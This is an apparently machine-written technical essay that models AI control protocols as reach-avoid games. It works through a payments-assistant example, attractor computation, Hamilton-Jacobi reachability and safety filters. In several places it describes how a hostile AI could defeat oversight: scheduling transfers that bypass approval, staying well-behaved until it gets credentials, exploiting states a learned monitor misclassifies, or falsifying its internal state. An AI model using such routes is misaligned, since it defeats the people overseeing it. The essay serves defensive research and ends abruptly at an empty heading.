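# Reach-Avoid Games as a Formal Model for AI Control Protocols

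## What is a reach-avoid game, and how does it describe a supervised AI?

A reach-avoid game is a two-player game on the states of a system, in which one player tries to bring the system into a given set of states and the other tries to keep it out. Mathematicians first studied these games as pursuit problems, such as a missile chasing an aircraft. Engineers now use them to analyse collision avoidance and to design controllers for machines and software.

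The same kind of game can describe a supervised AI. One player, the untrusted AI, is a language-model agent that proposes actions such as reading a file, sending a message or paying a bill. The other player, the protocol, is a combination of software and people that allows each action, blocks it, replaces it or halts the agent. The failure set contains every state of the system that counts as unacceptable harm. A hostile AI tries to reach the failure set, and the protocol tries to avoid it. Whether the protocol can succeed no matter what the AI proposes then has a definite answer, at least when there are few states and both players can see them.

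### A payments assistant

Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to pay invoices. The assistant starts without access to the bank account and has to ask for a payment credential before it can pay anything. The protocol decides whether to grant one. With a credential, the assistant can pay the right invoice, but it can also try to send money to the wrong account, either immediately or by scheduling a transfer for later. The protocol decides whether to approve such a transfer if it is immediate, but the bank's software executes a scheduled one at the set time without the protocol's approval.

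| State | Situation | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Ordinary work, no credential | AI | Stay in s0, or request a credential (to p1) |
| p1 | A credential request is pending | Protocol | Grant it (to s1) or refuse it (to s0) |
| s1 | The AI holds a credential | AI | Pay the right invoice (to G), request an immediate wrong transfer (to p2), or schedule a wrong transfer (to s2) |
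| p2 | An immediate wrong transfer awaits approval | Protocol | Allow it (to F) or refuse it (to s1) |
| s2 | A wrong transfer is on the schedule | Nobody | The transfer executes by itself (to F) |
| G | The right invoice has gone through | Nobody | Play stays here |
| F | Money has gone to the wrong account | Nobody | Play stays here |

The failure set F contains a single state, and G is the goal of the work. F is permanent because a wire transfer cannot be reversed. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) models language-model agents in much the same way. It also gives a wired payment as an example of an irreversible action, and it assumes that a system that enters an unsafe state stays there.

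A state has to record everything about the past that affects what can happen next. The assistant's inbox may look the same in s0 and s1, but they are different states because in s1 the assistant holds a credential that lets it do things it cannot do in s0. For real agents, Baheri and Wei replace the transcript, which grows without limit, with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent holds write capability or whether an irreversible call has already executed. If the list leaves out a relevant fact, the game no longer matches the system.

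### Plays, strategies and winning

The payments example is a turn-based game on a graph. As Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues define such games in *Generalised Reachability Games* (2026), a token begins on a starting state. Each state belongs to one of the players, who moves the token from there along one of the outgoing arrows. The game goes on forever, so every state needs at least one outgoing arrow, which is why G and F have arrows back to themselves. It makes no difference which player owns a state with only one outgoing arrow, like s2. The resulting infinite sequence of states is called a play. In one play of the payments game, the sequence is s0, p1, s1, p2, s1, G, G, G and so on. The assistant gets its credential, asks to send money to the wrong account, is refused, and then pays the invoice.

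A strategy is a complete plan for one player. Formally, it is a function that takes the whole history of play up to a state that player owns and returns one of the available next states. Because a strategy can depend on the whole history, the protocol has many more strategies than the four that come from fixing one answer at p1 and one at p2. For example, it could grant a credential only if the assistant has never asked for a wrong transfer, or it could grant every third request. The AI's strategy can also depend on the history, so the AI could behave well for a thousand steps and then ask for a wrong transfer. Once both players have fixed their strategies, only one play is possible, because the game does not yet include chance.

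The AI wins a play if the token ever lands in the failure set; otherwise, the protocol wins. *Games on Graphs* (2024) points out that a finite number of moves can show that a safety condition has failed but cannot, in general, show that it will continue to hold. Even if the assistant has stayed in s0 for a year, the protocol has not yet won, and observing it for longer will not change that. Showing that the protocol will win requires reasoning about what the players could do from s0. This difference matters when comparing such reasoning with control evaluations, which are experiments in which a red team plays the hostile AI.

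The failure set F can hold many kinds of harm. If the firm also wants to rule out a leaked customer file or a deleted ledger, it adds those states to F, and the AI wins by reaching any one of them. Harm that requires several separate events is harder to analyze. Bose and colleagues study games in which the reaching player has to visit several target sets, in any order. A computer can decide the winner in polynomial time when there is one target set, but the problem is PSPACE-complete when there are several, and they show that this holds even when each set has only three members. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. This is a practical reason to define failure as reaching any one of the harmful states, wherever that definition is accurate.

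### One protocol strategy against every AI strategy

So far only plays have winners. The protocol wins from a *state* if it has one strategy that wins every play starting there, whatever the AI does. The states with this property make up the safe set. With σ for a protocol strategy and τ for an AI strategy:

safe set = { v : there is a σ such that, for every τ, the play from v never enters F }

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters. The protocol has to choose σ without knowing τ, and the same σ has to work against every τ. If the order were reversed, each attack would only need some σ that defeats it, and that σ could be chosen with knowledge of the attack. Suppose two payments go out at the same moment, the AI corrupts one of them, and the protocol has time to inspect only one. The reversed condition holds, because inspecting the corrupted payment would catch the attack. The original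 condition fails, because no single choice of inspection works against both possible attacks.

In the inspection example, the players choose simultaneously. In the payments game, they take turns and both see the current state, which makes the two orders equivalent. This follows from a theorem in *Games on Graphs* about reachability games on finite graphs, which states that from every state, one of the two players has a winning strategy. So if the protocol has no strategy that beats every AI strategy, the AI has a strategy that beats every protocol strategy. The theorem requires turn-taking and full sight of the state, and a real protocol may have neither.

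### Why the AI's intentions drop out

The game includes a hostile player but needs no theory of why the AI would be hostile. An AI strategy is a function from histories to moves, and the function doesn't include motives. The assistant might request a wrong transfer because it has a plan of its own, because somebody hid an instruction in an invoice, or because it misread an account number. If it makes the same requests at the same points in the same histories, its strategy is the same in all three cases. A protocol strategy that wins against every function wins against this one, and also against the function of an assistant that never makes a mistake, so the firm doesn't have to decide which kind of assistant it has bought.

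Work on AI agents relies on this feature. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) describes a controller in which an untrusted source proposes several actions ahead and a trusted core commits only to those that pass its checks. Every guarantee depends only on the trusted core, so the guarantees hold even if the source is adversarial. Baheri and Wei let the controller be any rule that chooses the next action without looking into the future. The rule may use the entire transcript, change over time and randomise. Their certificate, a proved bound on the risk of failure, "belongs to the interface, not the model", so a developer can replace one language model with another and keep the bound, provided the environment, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same.

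Baheri and Wei also show that a guarantee for one controller may not hold for another. In a simulated file system, they logged 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never took a harmful route, and built several filters from these logs. One filter used a certificate that covered only the scripted agent. It certified zero risk, which was correct for that agent, and forbade nothing. An adversarial controller placed behind the same filter reached an unsafe state with probability 1.

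Covering every strategy makes the game pessimistic. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, stress that the opponent in such a game is a worst case, not a statistically calibrated prediction. They also note that rigidly pessimistic assumptions have often made automated systems overly conservative in ordinary situations. Even if the payments assistant is honest 999 times out of 1,000, the game does not use that information. Control engineers reduce the pessimism by limiting the opponent's moves. When they analyze aircraft collision avoidance, for example, they fix how much thrust each aircraft can apply.

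The corresponding limits on an AI are which tools it has and what its credentials permit. Assumptions about these limits carry some risk, but an engineer can inspect them, unlike an assumption about what the AI wants. The analysis then depends on the list of moves being complete. If the real assistant can also edit the payee on an invoice that the protocol has already approved, the table above lacks that move, and its conclusions don't protect the firm against it.

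### From pursuit games to graphs

The theory goes back to Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who joined the RAND Corporation in 1948. Breitner (2003), in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, dates the basic ideas to a RAND paper of November 1951 called *Games of pursuit*. That 1951 paper contained rough versions of dynamic programming and of backward analysis, or working from the end of a game towards its beginning. Isaacs (1954), in *Differential Games II*, examined the mathematical definition of a differential game, in which both players act continuously and differential equations govern how the state changes. The theory appeared only in internal RAND papers and memoranda until Isaacs's book on the subject came out in 1965.

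A strategy in a pursuit game has to respond to events. A pilot who plotted a whole escape course in advance and stuck to it would be easy to intercept. Bernhard (2015) writes in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* that closed-loop strategies, which react to the state of play, are "of the essence" in these problems. The protocol's strategy is a function of the history for the same reason.

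Control engineers adopted the theory to reason about safety. Bajcsy and Fisac describe robust dynamic game theory, in the line from Isaacs, as the core framework for the safety of automated systems that interact with people. In this framework, the system looks for a strategy that stays safe against a "virtual" human adversary. Computer scientists came to similar games through automata theory and logic. According to *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for solving mean-payoff parity games* (2018), games on graphs first helped to simplify some notoriously complex proofs in those fields. They later became a model for automatically checking whether a system meets its specification and for constructing controllers that are correct by design. Graphs suit the payments assistant better than differential equations do, because the assistant either holds a credential or does not.

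### Two meanings of "reach-avoid"

These traditions use "reach-avoid" differently. In control theory, the term usually describes two tasks performed by one player. *Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald, 2024) defines a reach-avoid problem as one in which an agent seeks a target while avoiding obstacles. In the game version, an antagonist tries to stop the agent, which is the system being protected. With a supervised AI, the tasks are split between two players, with the AI trying to reach the target and the protocol trying to avoid that outcome.

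The same probability bound can be strong or weak depending on whether it applies to reaching a target or an unsafe state. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) derives lower bounds on the probability that a system reaches its target while staying safe, so a bound of 0.95 is a strong guarantee. Baheri and Wei also call their requirement "reach-avoid", but they derive upper bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so a bound of 0.95 would guarantee almost nothing.

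Authors cast the players differently as well, and the AI is not always the one under suspicion:

| Setting | Who tries to reach | Who tries to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised AI | The untrusted AI, aiming at failure | The protocol |
| Goktas and colleagues | The protected agent, aiming at its target | An antagonist |
| Bose and colleagues | "Eve", who stands for the system | "Adam", who stands for its environment |
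| Bajcsy and Fisac | A virtual human adversary, aiming at failure | The AI |

Most of this is only a change of names. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) observes that winning with a reachability objective corresponds to defeating an opponent with a safety objective. A theorem about when Eve can reach her target is therefore also a theorem about when an untrusted AI can reach the failure set, even though Eve was meant to be on the designers' side. In control theory, however, the target adds a second requirement for the protected player.

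### Why usefulness needs a second objective

The winning condition of the payments game does not involve G, so the protocol wins if the assistant stays in s0 forever. The only way to G leads through s1, so a protocol that refuses every credential request wins even though no invoice is ever paid. Baheri and Wei meet the same problem in their own setting. They prove that a filter that permits only halting satisfies any limit on risk, and they call it "safe and useless". Bajcsy and Fisac remark that if avoiding failure were enough, "we could simply not turn it on".

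Adopting the control-theory meaning, in which the protocol must bring the system to G while keeping it out of F, would not repair this, because the AI owns s0. A hostile assistant can stay there forever, and no protocol strategy can make it request a credential or use one to pay an invoice. Since the protocol must win against every AI strategy, it would lose this stricter game from the outset, whether or not it could prevent harm.

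It seems better to judge safety and usefulness separately, under different assumptions about the AI. Safety has to hold for every AI strategy, while usefulness is how much a cooperative AI could get done under the same protocol. Baheri and Wei take roughly this approach. Among the filters that keep risk within the limit, they look for one that forbids as little as possible. They weight each action by how often a goal-directed reference agent uses it, so forbidding an action that the task never needs counts for almost nothing. Bajcsy and Fisac similarly treat the critical needs of the people the system serves as constraints that must always hold, and those people's other values as the objective to pursue within those constraints.

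For the firm in the example, a good protocol would let an honest assistant get from s0 to G while keeping a dishonest one out of F. Whether any protocol can do both with the moves in the table depends on which of the seven states are safe.

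## From which states can the protocol always prevent harm?

A short algorithm finds the exact safe set in a finite game where the players take turns and both see the current state. It works backwards from the failure set F, collecting every state from which the AI can force the system into F. These states form the attractor, and all other states are safe.

### Working backwards from failure

The algorithm starts with the set A₀ = F and looks for states from which the AI can force play into the set in one move. An AI state qualifies if at least one of its moves leads into the set, because the AI can choose that move. A protocol state qualifies only if all its moves lead into the set, because otherwise the protocol would choose one that doesn't. Game theorists call these states the controllable predecessors of the set, or Cpre for short. The algorithm adds them and repeats:

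Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ Cpre(Aₖ)

The set can only grow, and the graph is finite, so eventually a round adds nothing. In the payments game this happens in the fourth round.

| Round | State added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | F | It is the failure set |
| 1 | s2 | Its only move leads to F |
| 2 | s1 | The AI can schedule a wrong transfer, which leads to s2 |
| 3 | p2 | Allowing the transfer leads to F, and refusing it leads to s1 |
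| 4 | None | At p1 the protocol can still go back to s0, and s0 has no move into the set |

The attractor is {F, s2, s1, p2} and the safe set is {s0, p1, G}. Granting a credential request moves play to s1, which is in the attractor, so the protocol has to refuse every request. But the only way to G is also through s1, so no protocol with the moves in the original table can both prevent harm and let the work get done.

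Because s1 is in the attractor, the AI decides the outcome once play reaches s1. Harm will not necessarily follow, since an honest assistant in s1 pays the right invoice.

p2 is lost even though the protocol can refuse the transfer there, because refusing sends play back to s1, where the AI can schedule a transfer instead. Adding a second reviewer at p2, or even blocking all immediate wrong transfers, would not help the firm, because the AI could still move from s1 to s2.

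### Requiring approval for scheduled transfers

Suppose the firm has its bank hold every scheduled transfer until the protocol approves it. Scheduling a wrong transfer now leads from s1 to a new protocol state, p3, where the protocol can approve the transfer (to s2) or refuse it (back to s1).

The first round adds s2, as before. Only p3 has a move to s2, and the protocol can choose the other move there, so the second round adds nothing and the attractor shrinks to {F, s2}. The protocol can now grant the credential at p1, as long as it refuses wrong transfers at both p2 and p3. An honest assistant goes from s0 through p1 and s1 to G. A dishonest one can keep requesting wrong transfers forever without getting one.

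The firm could also leave scheduling unrestricted and let the protocol cancel a scheduled transfer before it executes. Then s2 becomes a protocol state with a move back to s1, and the attractor is {F}. In the game, this is at least as good as approval in advance. In practice, it depends on the protocol noticing the transfer in time, which is guaranteed in the game as long as both players see every state immediately.

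### Why one side always wins

The attractor also proves that from every state one of the two players can win, because it supplies the winning strategy.

Each state in the attractor can be numbered by the round in which it was added. At least one move leads to a lower-numbered state if the state belongs to the AI, and every move does if it belongs to the protocol. The AI can therefore reach F, whatever the protocol does, by always moving to a lower-numbered state. *Games and controller synthesis* (2021), an exercise sheet on reachability games, notes that the states added by round k are those from which the reaching player can get to the target in at most k moves. From p2, for example, the AI can reach F within three moves: the protocol refuses the immediate transfer, the AI schedules another, and the bank executes it.

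From any state outside the attractor, the protocol can prevent harm by always choosing moves that stay outside. It always has such a move on its turn, because a protocol state whose moves all led into the attractor would itself be part of the attractor. The AI cannot move into the attractor from outside, because any AI state with such a move would also be part of it. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) describes the states outside an attractor as a closed set for the player trying to reach the target, meaning that this player cannot leave the set and the opponent never has to.

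Neither strategy depends on how play reached the current state. In lecture slides on these games, Finkbeiner defines the attractor strategy as a fixed rule that puts all the states in some order and moves from each state in the attractor to the first available one in the layer below. So in the payments game, it is enough to consider the protocol's four strategies that fix one answer at p1 and one at p2. A protocol that grants credentials only to assistants with a clean record does no better in the original game, because a hostile AI can keep its record clean until it gets them. Once scheduled transfers need approval, the protocol doesn't need the record. If play starts in a safe state, the AI still fails even if it behaves well for a thousand steps first.

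The state records the relevant history instead, which can make the graph larger. Suppose the firm also counts paying the same invoice twice as a failure. The game then needs two versions of each state, one for before the first payment and one for after. This doubles the size of the graph, but the protocol still needs no memory of its own.

### How long the computation takes

*Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) describes a method that is faster than checking the whole graph in every round. Each protocol state has a counter for the number of its moves that still lead outside the set. Whenever a state joins the set, the program goes through the arrows that lead into that state. If an arrow comes from an AI state, that AI state joins too. If it comes from a protocol state, the program subtracts one from that protocol state's counter, and the state joins when its counter reaches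 zero.

The program handles each arrow at most once, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows. It can skip arrows that don't lead into the attractor. The original payments game has twelve arrows, and the program handles six of them. At the end, the counter at p1 is one, for the move back to s0, which is the only answer the protocol can safely give.

Some other objectives take longer to solve. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) lists a time proportional to the number of arrows for reaching or avoiding a set. The standard algorithm for visiting a set infinitely often takes time proportional to the number of arrows multiplied by the number of states. A firm would face this slower problem if it wanted a guarantee that invoices keep getting paid forever.

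Computing the attractor takes time linear in the size of the graph. For a graph with a million states and ten moves from each, that is on the order of ten million steps, which is easy for a laptop. But if a state is a list of yes-or-no facts about the agent, each additional fact can double the number of states, so the graph can grow exponentially with the length of the list. Twenty facts can give about a million states, and forty can give about a trillion.

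### Measuring the distance from failure

The attractor divides states into two classes, so it does not show by how much the system avoids failure. It also requires a finite list of states, but some quantities, such as an aircraft's position, vary continuously. Control engineers handle both problems by calculating how close the system comes to failure, rather than only whether it fails. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) describes this as converting a "game of kind" into a "game of degree". The analyst then solves an equation for the value of the new game and obtains the safe set from the solution.

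The first ingredient is a margin function ℓ, which is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. Engineers usually take the distance to the failure set, with a minus sign for states inside. If two aircraft have to stay five nautical miles apart, ℓ can be the distance between them minus five. Since a single entry into the failure set is enough to lose, the score of a play is the smallest margin that occurs at any time during it. The protocol tries to make this score as large as possible, and the AI tries to make it as small as possible. The value function is the score when both do their best from state x at time t, with play ending at time T:

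V(x, t) = min over AI strategies, max over protocol inputs, of the smallest ℓ between t and T

The safe set consists of the states where V is positive. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens et al., 2025), a paper on computing functions like V for robots, defines the game this way. Its adversary can respond to the other player's current and past inputs but not to future ones.

A simple case shows what V adds to ℓ. Suppose the firm has to keep a reserve account above a certain floor until the end of the day, and let x be the balance above the floor in thousands of euros, so that ℓ(x) = x. The AI can pay out at most three thousand euros an hour, and the protocol can recall at most two thousand an hour. In the worst case the account loses one thousand an hour, so

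V(x, t) = x − (T − t)

with time in hours. If eight hours remain and the balance is ten thousand above the floor, V is 2 and the state is safe. If the balance is five thousand above the floor, V is −3. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the AI can now force a failure, just as it can from s1 in the payments game. If the protocol could recall three thousand an hour, V would equal x, and every state above the floor would be safe.

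The attractor is a special case of the value function. Give F a margin of −1 and every other state a margin of +1, start with V = ℓ, and repeatedly apply the rule

V(state) = the smaller of ℓ(state) and V(next state)

where the protocol picks the next state with the highest value when it moves and the AI picks the one with the lowest. In each round, the value −1 spreads to exactly the states that join the attractor.

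### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

In continuous time there is no next state, and a differential equation takes the place of this rule. Let f(x, u, d) be the velocity of the system when the protocol's input is u and the AI's is d. As play goes on, V changes for two reasons: time passes, and the state moves. Its rate of change is therefore ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, u, d), where ∇V is the gradient, the direction in which V rises fastest. If both sides play their best and the smallest margin is still to come, V already predicts that margin correctly and has no reason to change. This gives Isaacs's equation:

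∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d) = 0

At the final time V equals ℓ, and the computation works backwards from there, much as the attractor algorithm works backwards from F.

On its own, this equation determines only whether the system is in the failure set at time T, so the protocol would count as successful even if the system entered the failure set and left before T. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, solve this problem by giving the adversary another input, a number between zero and one that multiplies the system's velocity. The adversary can set it to zero to freeze the system as soon as it enters the failure set. They prove that solving the modified game gives exactly the states from which the adversary can force the system into the failure set at some time up to T.

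Teoh and colleagues write the condition as a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

min { ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d),  ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0,  with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

At every state and time, neither term is negative and at least one is zero. If the second term is zero, the smallest margin is the present one. If the first is zero, Isaacs's equation holds and V equals a smaller margin reached later. The reserve account satisfies this condition. Its ∂V/∂t is 1, the gradient of V is 1 and the velocity under best play is −1, so the first term is zero. The second term is T − t, which is never negative.

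The same approach works for a player who has to reach a target as well as avoid obstacles. In *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*, Margellos and Lygeros (2009) use a function l that is negative inside the target and a function h that is negative outside the obstacles. The score is the larger of l at the final time and the maximum of h along the way. A single variational inequality describes the game's value V, and the player can reach the target while avoiding the obstacles from exactly the states where V ≤ 0. Their example is an aircraft that has to pass through a window in space and time, in uncertain wind, without coming too close to another aircraft. For a protocol facing a hostile AI, only the avoidance part applies.

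Value functions often have kinks, where the gradient does not exist. A kink can occur, for example, where turning left and turning right are equally good for a fleeing aircraft. Mathematicians therefore use a weaker notion of solution, called a viscosity solution, which allows kinks. Margellos and Lygeros prove that their value function is the only viscosity solution of their inequality, so an engineer who finds a viscosity solution has found the value function.

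Hirsch and colleagues show that the theorem of Mitchell and colleagues lacked a condition and can misclassify states where V is exactly zero. In their counterexample, a point moves sideways at a speed equal to the sum of the two players' inputs, while a second coordinate acts as a clock. The adversary wins only if the point is at exactly zero when the clock runs out. The controller can push with any strength from −1 to 1, but the adversary can push only with −1 or 1. By switching rapidly between these, the adversary can keep the point as close to zero as it likes, so V is zero. But the controller can always stop the point from ending at exactly zero. It waits until the switching has moved the point slightly to one side and then pushes that way at full strength, which the adversary can cancel but not reverse.

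The theorem holds if the velocities available to the adversary form a convex set, meaning that the adversary can also produce every velocity between any two of them. Hirsch and colleagues don't think this condition should worry practitioners. An engineer can treat states with V = 0 as unsafe, which at worst excludes a few safe ones.

The method is accurate for small systems. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on two vehicles in a plane, each with a fixed speed and a limited rate of turn, one trying to get within a certain distance of the other. Three numbers describe this system, two for the pursuer's position relative to the evader and one for its relative heading. The exact answer is known, and the method's average error over about 240,000 points on the boundary of the unsafe set was less than 3% of a grid cell. They also applied precomputed sets to about 1,600 cases based on air traffic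 data from northern California and Nevada. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

### Why grids fail in higher dimensions

To solve the equation numerically, a program divides the space of states into a grid and stores a value at each point. With 100 points along each dimension, a three-dimensional system needs a million values, and a six-dimensional system needs a trillion, which take up about eight terabytes at eight bytes each. Computing time grows at least as fast as the number of values.

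Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2005 that they could study systems with one to three dimensions interactively, while four or five dimensions were slow but feasible. Twenty years later, Teoh and colleagues reported that grid methods were practical only for systems with fewer than six dimensions. Better hardware helps little because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, a computer with a million times as much memory can handle only three more dimensions.

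Even in few dimensions, a grid solution doesn't quite prove that a state is safe. Mitchell and colleagues designed their program to be as accurate as possible, not to err on the safe side, and they note that its error can go in either direction, so a state close to the boundary can be classified as safe when it isn't. They mention other numerical schemes, based on viability theory, that guarantee the direction of the error but locate the boundary less precisely.

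Some methods can handle slightly larger systems by giving up part of the safe set. In *Reach-Avoid Problems via Sum-of-Squares Optimization and Dynamic Programming*, Landry, Chen and colleagues (2018) consider systems whose velocities are polynomials and search only for polynomial value functions. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, they write it as a sum of squares, which standard optimization software can search for. Not every non-negative polynomial has this form, so the method misses some winning states, but the states it finds are guaranteed to be winning. They used it to compute a set for two cars in six dimensions, which they believed no general numerical method had done before.

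This seems hard to apply to an AI agent that reads files and sends messages, because such an agent has no velocity to express as a polynomial. Its state is closer to the list of yes-or-no facts, for which the attractor algorithm is exact but the number of states doubles with each added fact. In both settings, the analyst has to describe the system with few variables or accept an approximation.

### Learning the value function

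A neural network can estimate V from a state without using a grid. Training adjusts the network until its estimates roughly satisfy the equation.

If the game has no fixed end, the rule for V that reproduces the attractor can have more than one solution. In the payments game, setting V to −1 in every state also satisfies the rule, although that would mean no state is safe. The attractor algorithm avoids this false solution by starting from V = ℓ. A neural network starts from arbitrary weights, so it may end up at a false solution.

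Discounting removes the false solutions. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the value of the next state by a factor γ between zero and one. Their update rule is

new V(x) = min { c(x), max { r(x), γ · (max over u, min over d, of V(next state)) } }

where c is positive as long as the system obeys its constraints and r is positive at the target. If two people start with different guesses for V and both apply this rule, the largest difference between their guesses shrinks at least by the factor γ each time. All guesses therefore converge to the same function. With earlier discounted methods, the correct set emerged only as γ approached one. Li and colleagues prove that theirs gives exactly the right set for any γ below one.

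For a game of pure avoidance, they set r to −1 everywhere. V is then exactly zero at safe states and negative at all others. In the original payments game with γ = 0.9, the values come out as follows:

| State | Round in which it joins the attractor | V |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | −1 |
| s2 | 1 | −0.9 |
| s1 | 2 | −0.81 |
| p2 | 3 | −0.729 |
| s0, p1, G | Never | 0 |

A state that joins the attractor in round k has the value −0.9ᵏ. If a program stores a separate value for each state, these values identify the safe states as well as the attractor does. A neural network only approximates them. A state from which the AI needs fifty moves to cause harm has a value of about −0.005, so if the network's errors are as large as 0.01, its output cannot distinguish this state from a safe one, whose value is 0. A learned value function is therefore least reliable for slow attacks. Raising γ to 0.99 changes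 that state's value to about −0.6, but then each update is guaranteed to remove only 1% of the remaining error, and training takes longer.

Li and colleagues use conservative Q-learning to try to make the errors fall on the cautious side. They call the result a conservative approximation of the set and report that their experiments suggest the method is reliable.

Other researchers keep the continuous equation and train a network to satisfy it at randomly sampled states and times, a method called DeepReach. Teoh and colleagues point out that it can converge slowly and inaccurately, partly because the equation gives the network a weak training signal. Another approach trains a controller and an adversary against each other, but this training can be unstable.

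Their own method adds simulated games to DeepReach. From a sampled state, one player tries many random variations of its inputs and keeps the best, while the other follows the current estimate of V. The players then swap roles, and the network learns from the scores of both sets of games. The method clearly outperformed existing methods in simulation, and they also ran it on real robots.

These results measure how well a controller does against particular opponents. The same is true of *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis in which a humanoid robot learns a value function from camera images and laser scans. The thesis compares versions of the system by how often the robot collides with obstacles and how close it comes to them. Training covers only the AI strategies that the search found, which is not enough to show that a state is in the safe set.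 A hostile AI would also have a reason to look for states that the network wrongly classifies as safe.

Checking the learned function afterwards can recover a guarantee. On a finite graph, the protocol can keep play forever within the set of states that the network labels safe if no state in the set is in F, every AI state in the set leads only to states in the set, and every protocol state in the set has at least one move to a state in the set. This is true however the labels were produced, and checking it takes a single pass over the arrows. With continuous states, the corresponding condition has to hold at every point of the space, and checking it on a grid requires the exponential computation that the network was supposed to avoid.

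## How does the solution become a rule for allowing and blocking actions?

Given the safe set, a protocol does not need to plan ahead while the AI is working. When the AI proposes an action, the protocol computes the state that would follow and allows the action if that state is in the safe set. Otherwise, it blocks the action or replaces it with another. Engineers call this mechanism a safety filter.

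For the payments assistant, the filter is a short list:

| What the AI asks for | Original game | Game in which scheduled transfers need approval |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | Refuse | Grant |
| An immediate wrong transfer | Does not arise | Refuse |
| A scheduled wrong transfer | Does not arise | Refuse |

The assistant in the original game never reaches a transfer without a credential. In the second game, the filter can wait until the assistant requests a wrong transfer.

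### The three parts of a filter

Bajcsy and Fisac divide a filter into three parts. The fallback policy is designed only to avoid failure. The monitor checks whether the fallback policy could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. The intervention rule allows the action if it passes this check and otherwise replaces it with one that does, such as the fallback policy's action.

The reserve account from the previous section shows when such a filter acts. The value is the balance above the floor, in thousands of euros, minus the hours left. With ten thousand euros above the floor and eight hours left, the value is 2. The fallback policy is to recall money at the full rate of two thousand euros an hour.

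If the AI pays out one thousand an hour, the balance in thousands and the number of hours left both fall by one each hour, so the value stays at 2 and the filter never recalls anything. If the AI pays out its maximum of three thousand an hour, the value falls by two an hour and would reach zero after one hour. Just before that, the filter starts recalling two thousand an hour, so the balance then falls by only one thousand an hour and ends the day just above the floor.

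The filter runs the fallback policy only when the AI's next action would leave the safe set. It can't wait any longer, because outside the safe set the AI can force a failure. Acting sooner would block actions it could have allowed. A protocol that ran the fallback policy all day, for example, would be safe but would keep recalling money from an assistant that was paying ordinary invoices. The filter based on the exact safe set is therefore the least restrictive one that is still safe.

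A filter also works with a weaker fallback policy, but it has to intervene earlier. If the protocol could recall only one thousand an hour, the account could lose two thousand an hour in the worst case. The protocol would then need a margin of more than sixteen thousand for eight hours, so ten thousand would be too little. If the protocol could instead freeze all payouts at once, the filter could wait until the balance was almost at the floor.

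### A theorem about any task policy

Bajcsy and Fisac designed their filter for a game in which the AI is the protector and the opponent is a worst-case human user. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot recommends putting a bowl in the microwave, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the child may choose a metal bowl. A filter would change the recommendation to a microwave-safe bowl.

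The full state of this game consists of the state of the world and the internal states of the human and the AI. The AI has no direct access to the human's beliefs and intentions and may observe little of the world, so the analysis uses only the AI's internal state, z. For a chatbot, z could be the list of numbers a language model uses to encode the conversation so far. The failure set contains every z in which the AI assesses that someone may have been harmed. The value function has the same form as before, with z as the state.

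Their Theorem 1 applies to an AI with any task policy, meaning a rule for choosing its actions when no filter interferes. If the monitor classifies the starting state as safe under the fallback policy, then z never enters the failure set, whatever the human does within the assumed limits. This holds because the filter allows an action only if the fallback policy could keep the system safe afterwards, so the fallback policy is still available at the next step. The argument requires the monitor to predict correctly what the fallback policy can achieve.

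The theorem holds for any task policy, including a hostile one. This is not enough on its own for a protocol that controls an untrusted AI, because the theorem's conclusion is about z, which is part of the AI. In Bajcsy and Fisac's design, the AI model has an encoder, which turns observations into z, and a decoder, which turns z into a proposed action. The decoder can be anything, but the encoder has to be trustworthy because the monitor, the failure set and the limits on human behaviour are all defined in terms of z.

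Suppose the payments assistant holds a credential, but its internal state is the same as if it didn't. The monitor then evaluates its requests as though the game were still in s0. Money can go to the wrong account while z stays outside the failure set, without contradicting the theorem. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish the failures the AI infers from the real failures, which they call the privileged failure set. Their example is a chatbot that does not notice the psychological effect of a racist remark. Such gaps are mistakes in an honest AI, but a hostile AI could create them on purpose.

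The protocol can close this gap by keeping its own record of the state. The bank has a record of who holds a credential, and a log outside the AI can record every tool call. If the protocol computes z from these sources, then by the same argument the firm is protected against a hostile assistant. Here the assistant is the arbitrary task policy, and the bank and the firm's suppliers replace the worst-case human.

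This repair loses some of the advantages Bajcsy and Fisac see in using the AI's internal state. A language model may recognise dangers that nobody would think to list, such as metal in a microwave, whereas a bank's records cover only what the bank chose to record. They also expect the assurances to become stronger as AI models become more capable. That seems plausible if the model is honest, but greater capability may make a hostile model's misleading internal state harder to detect.

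### Shields and supervisors

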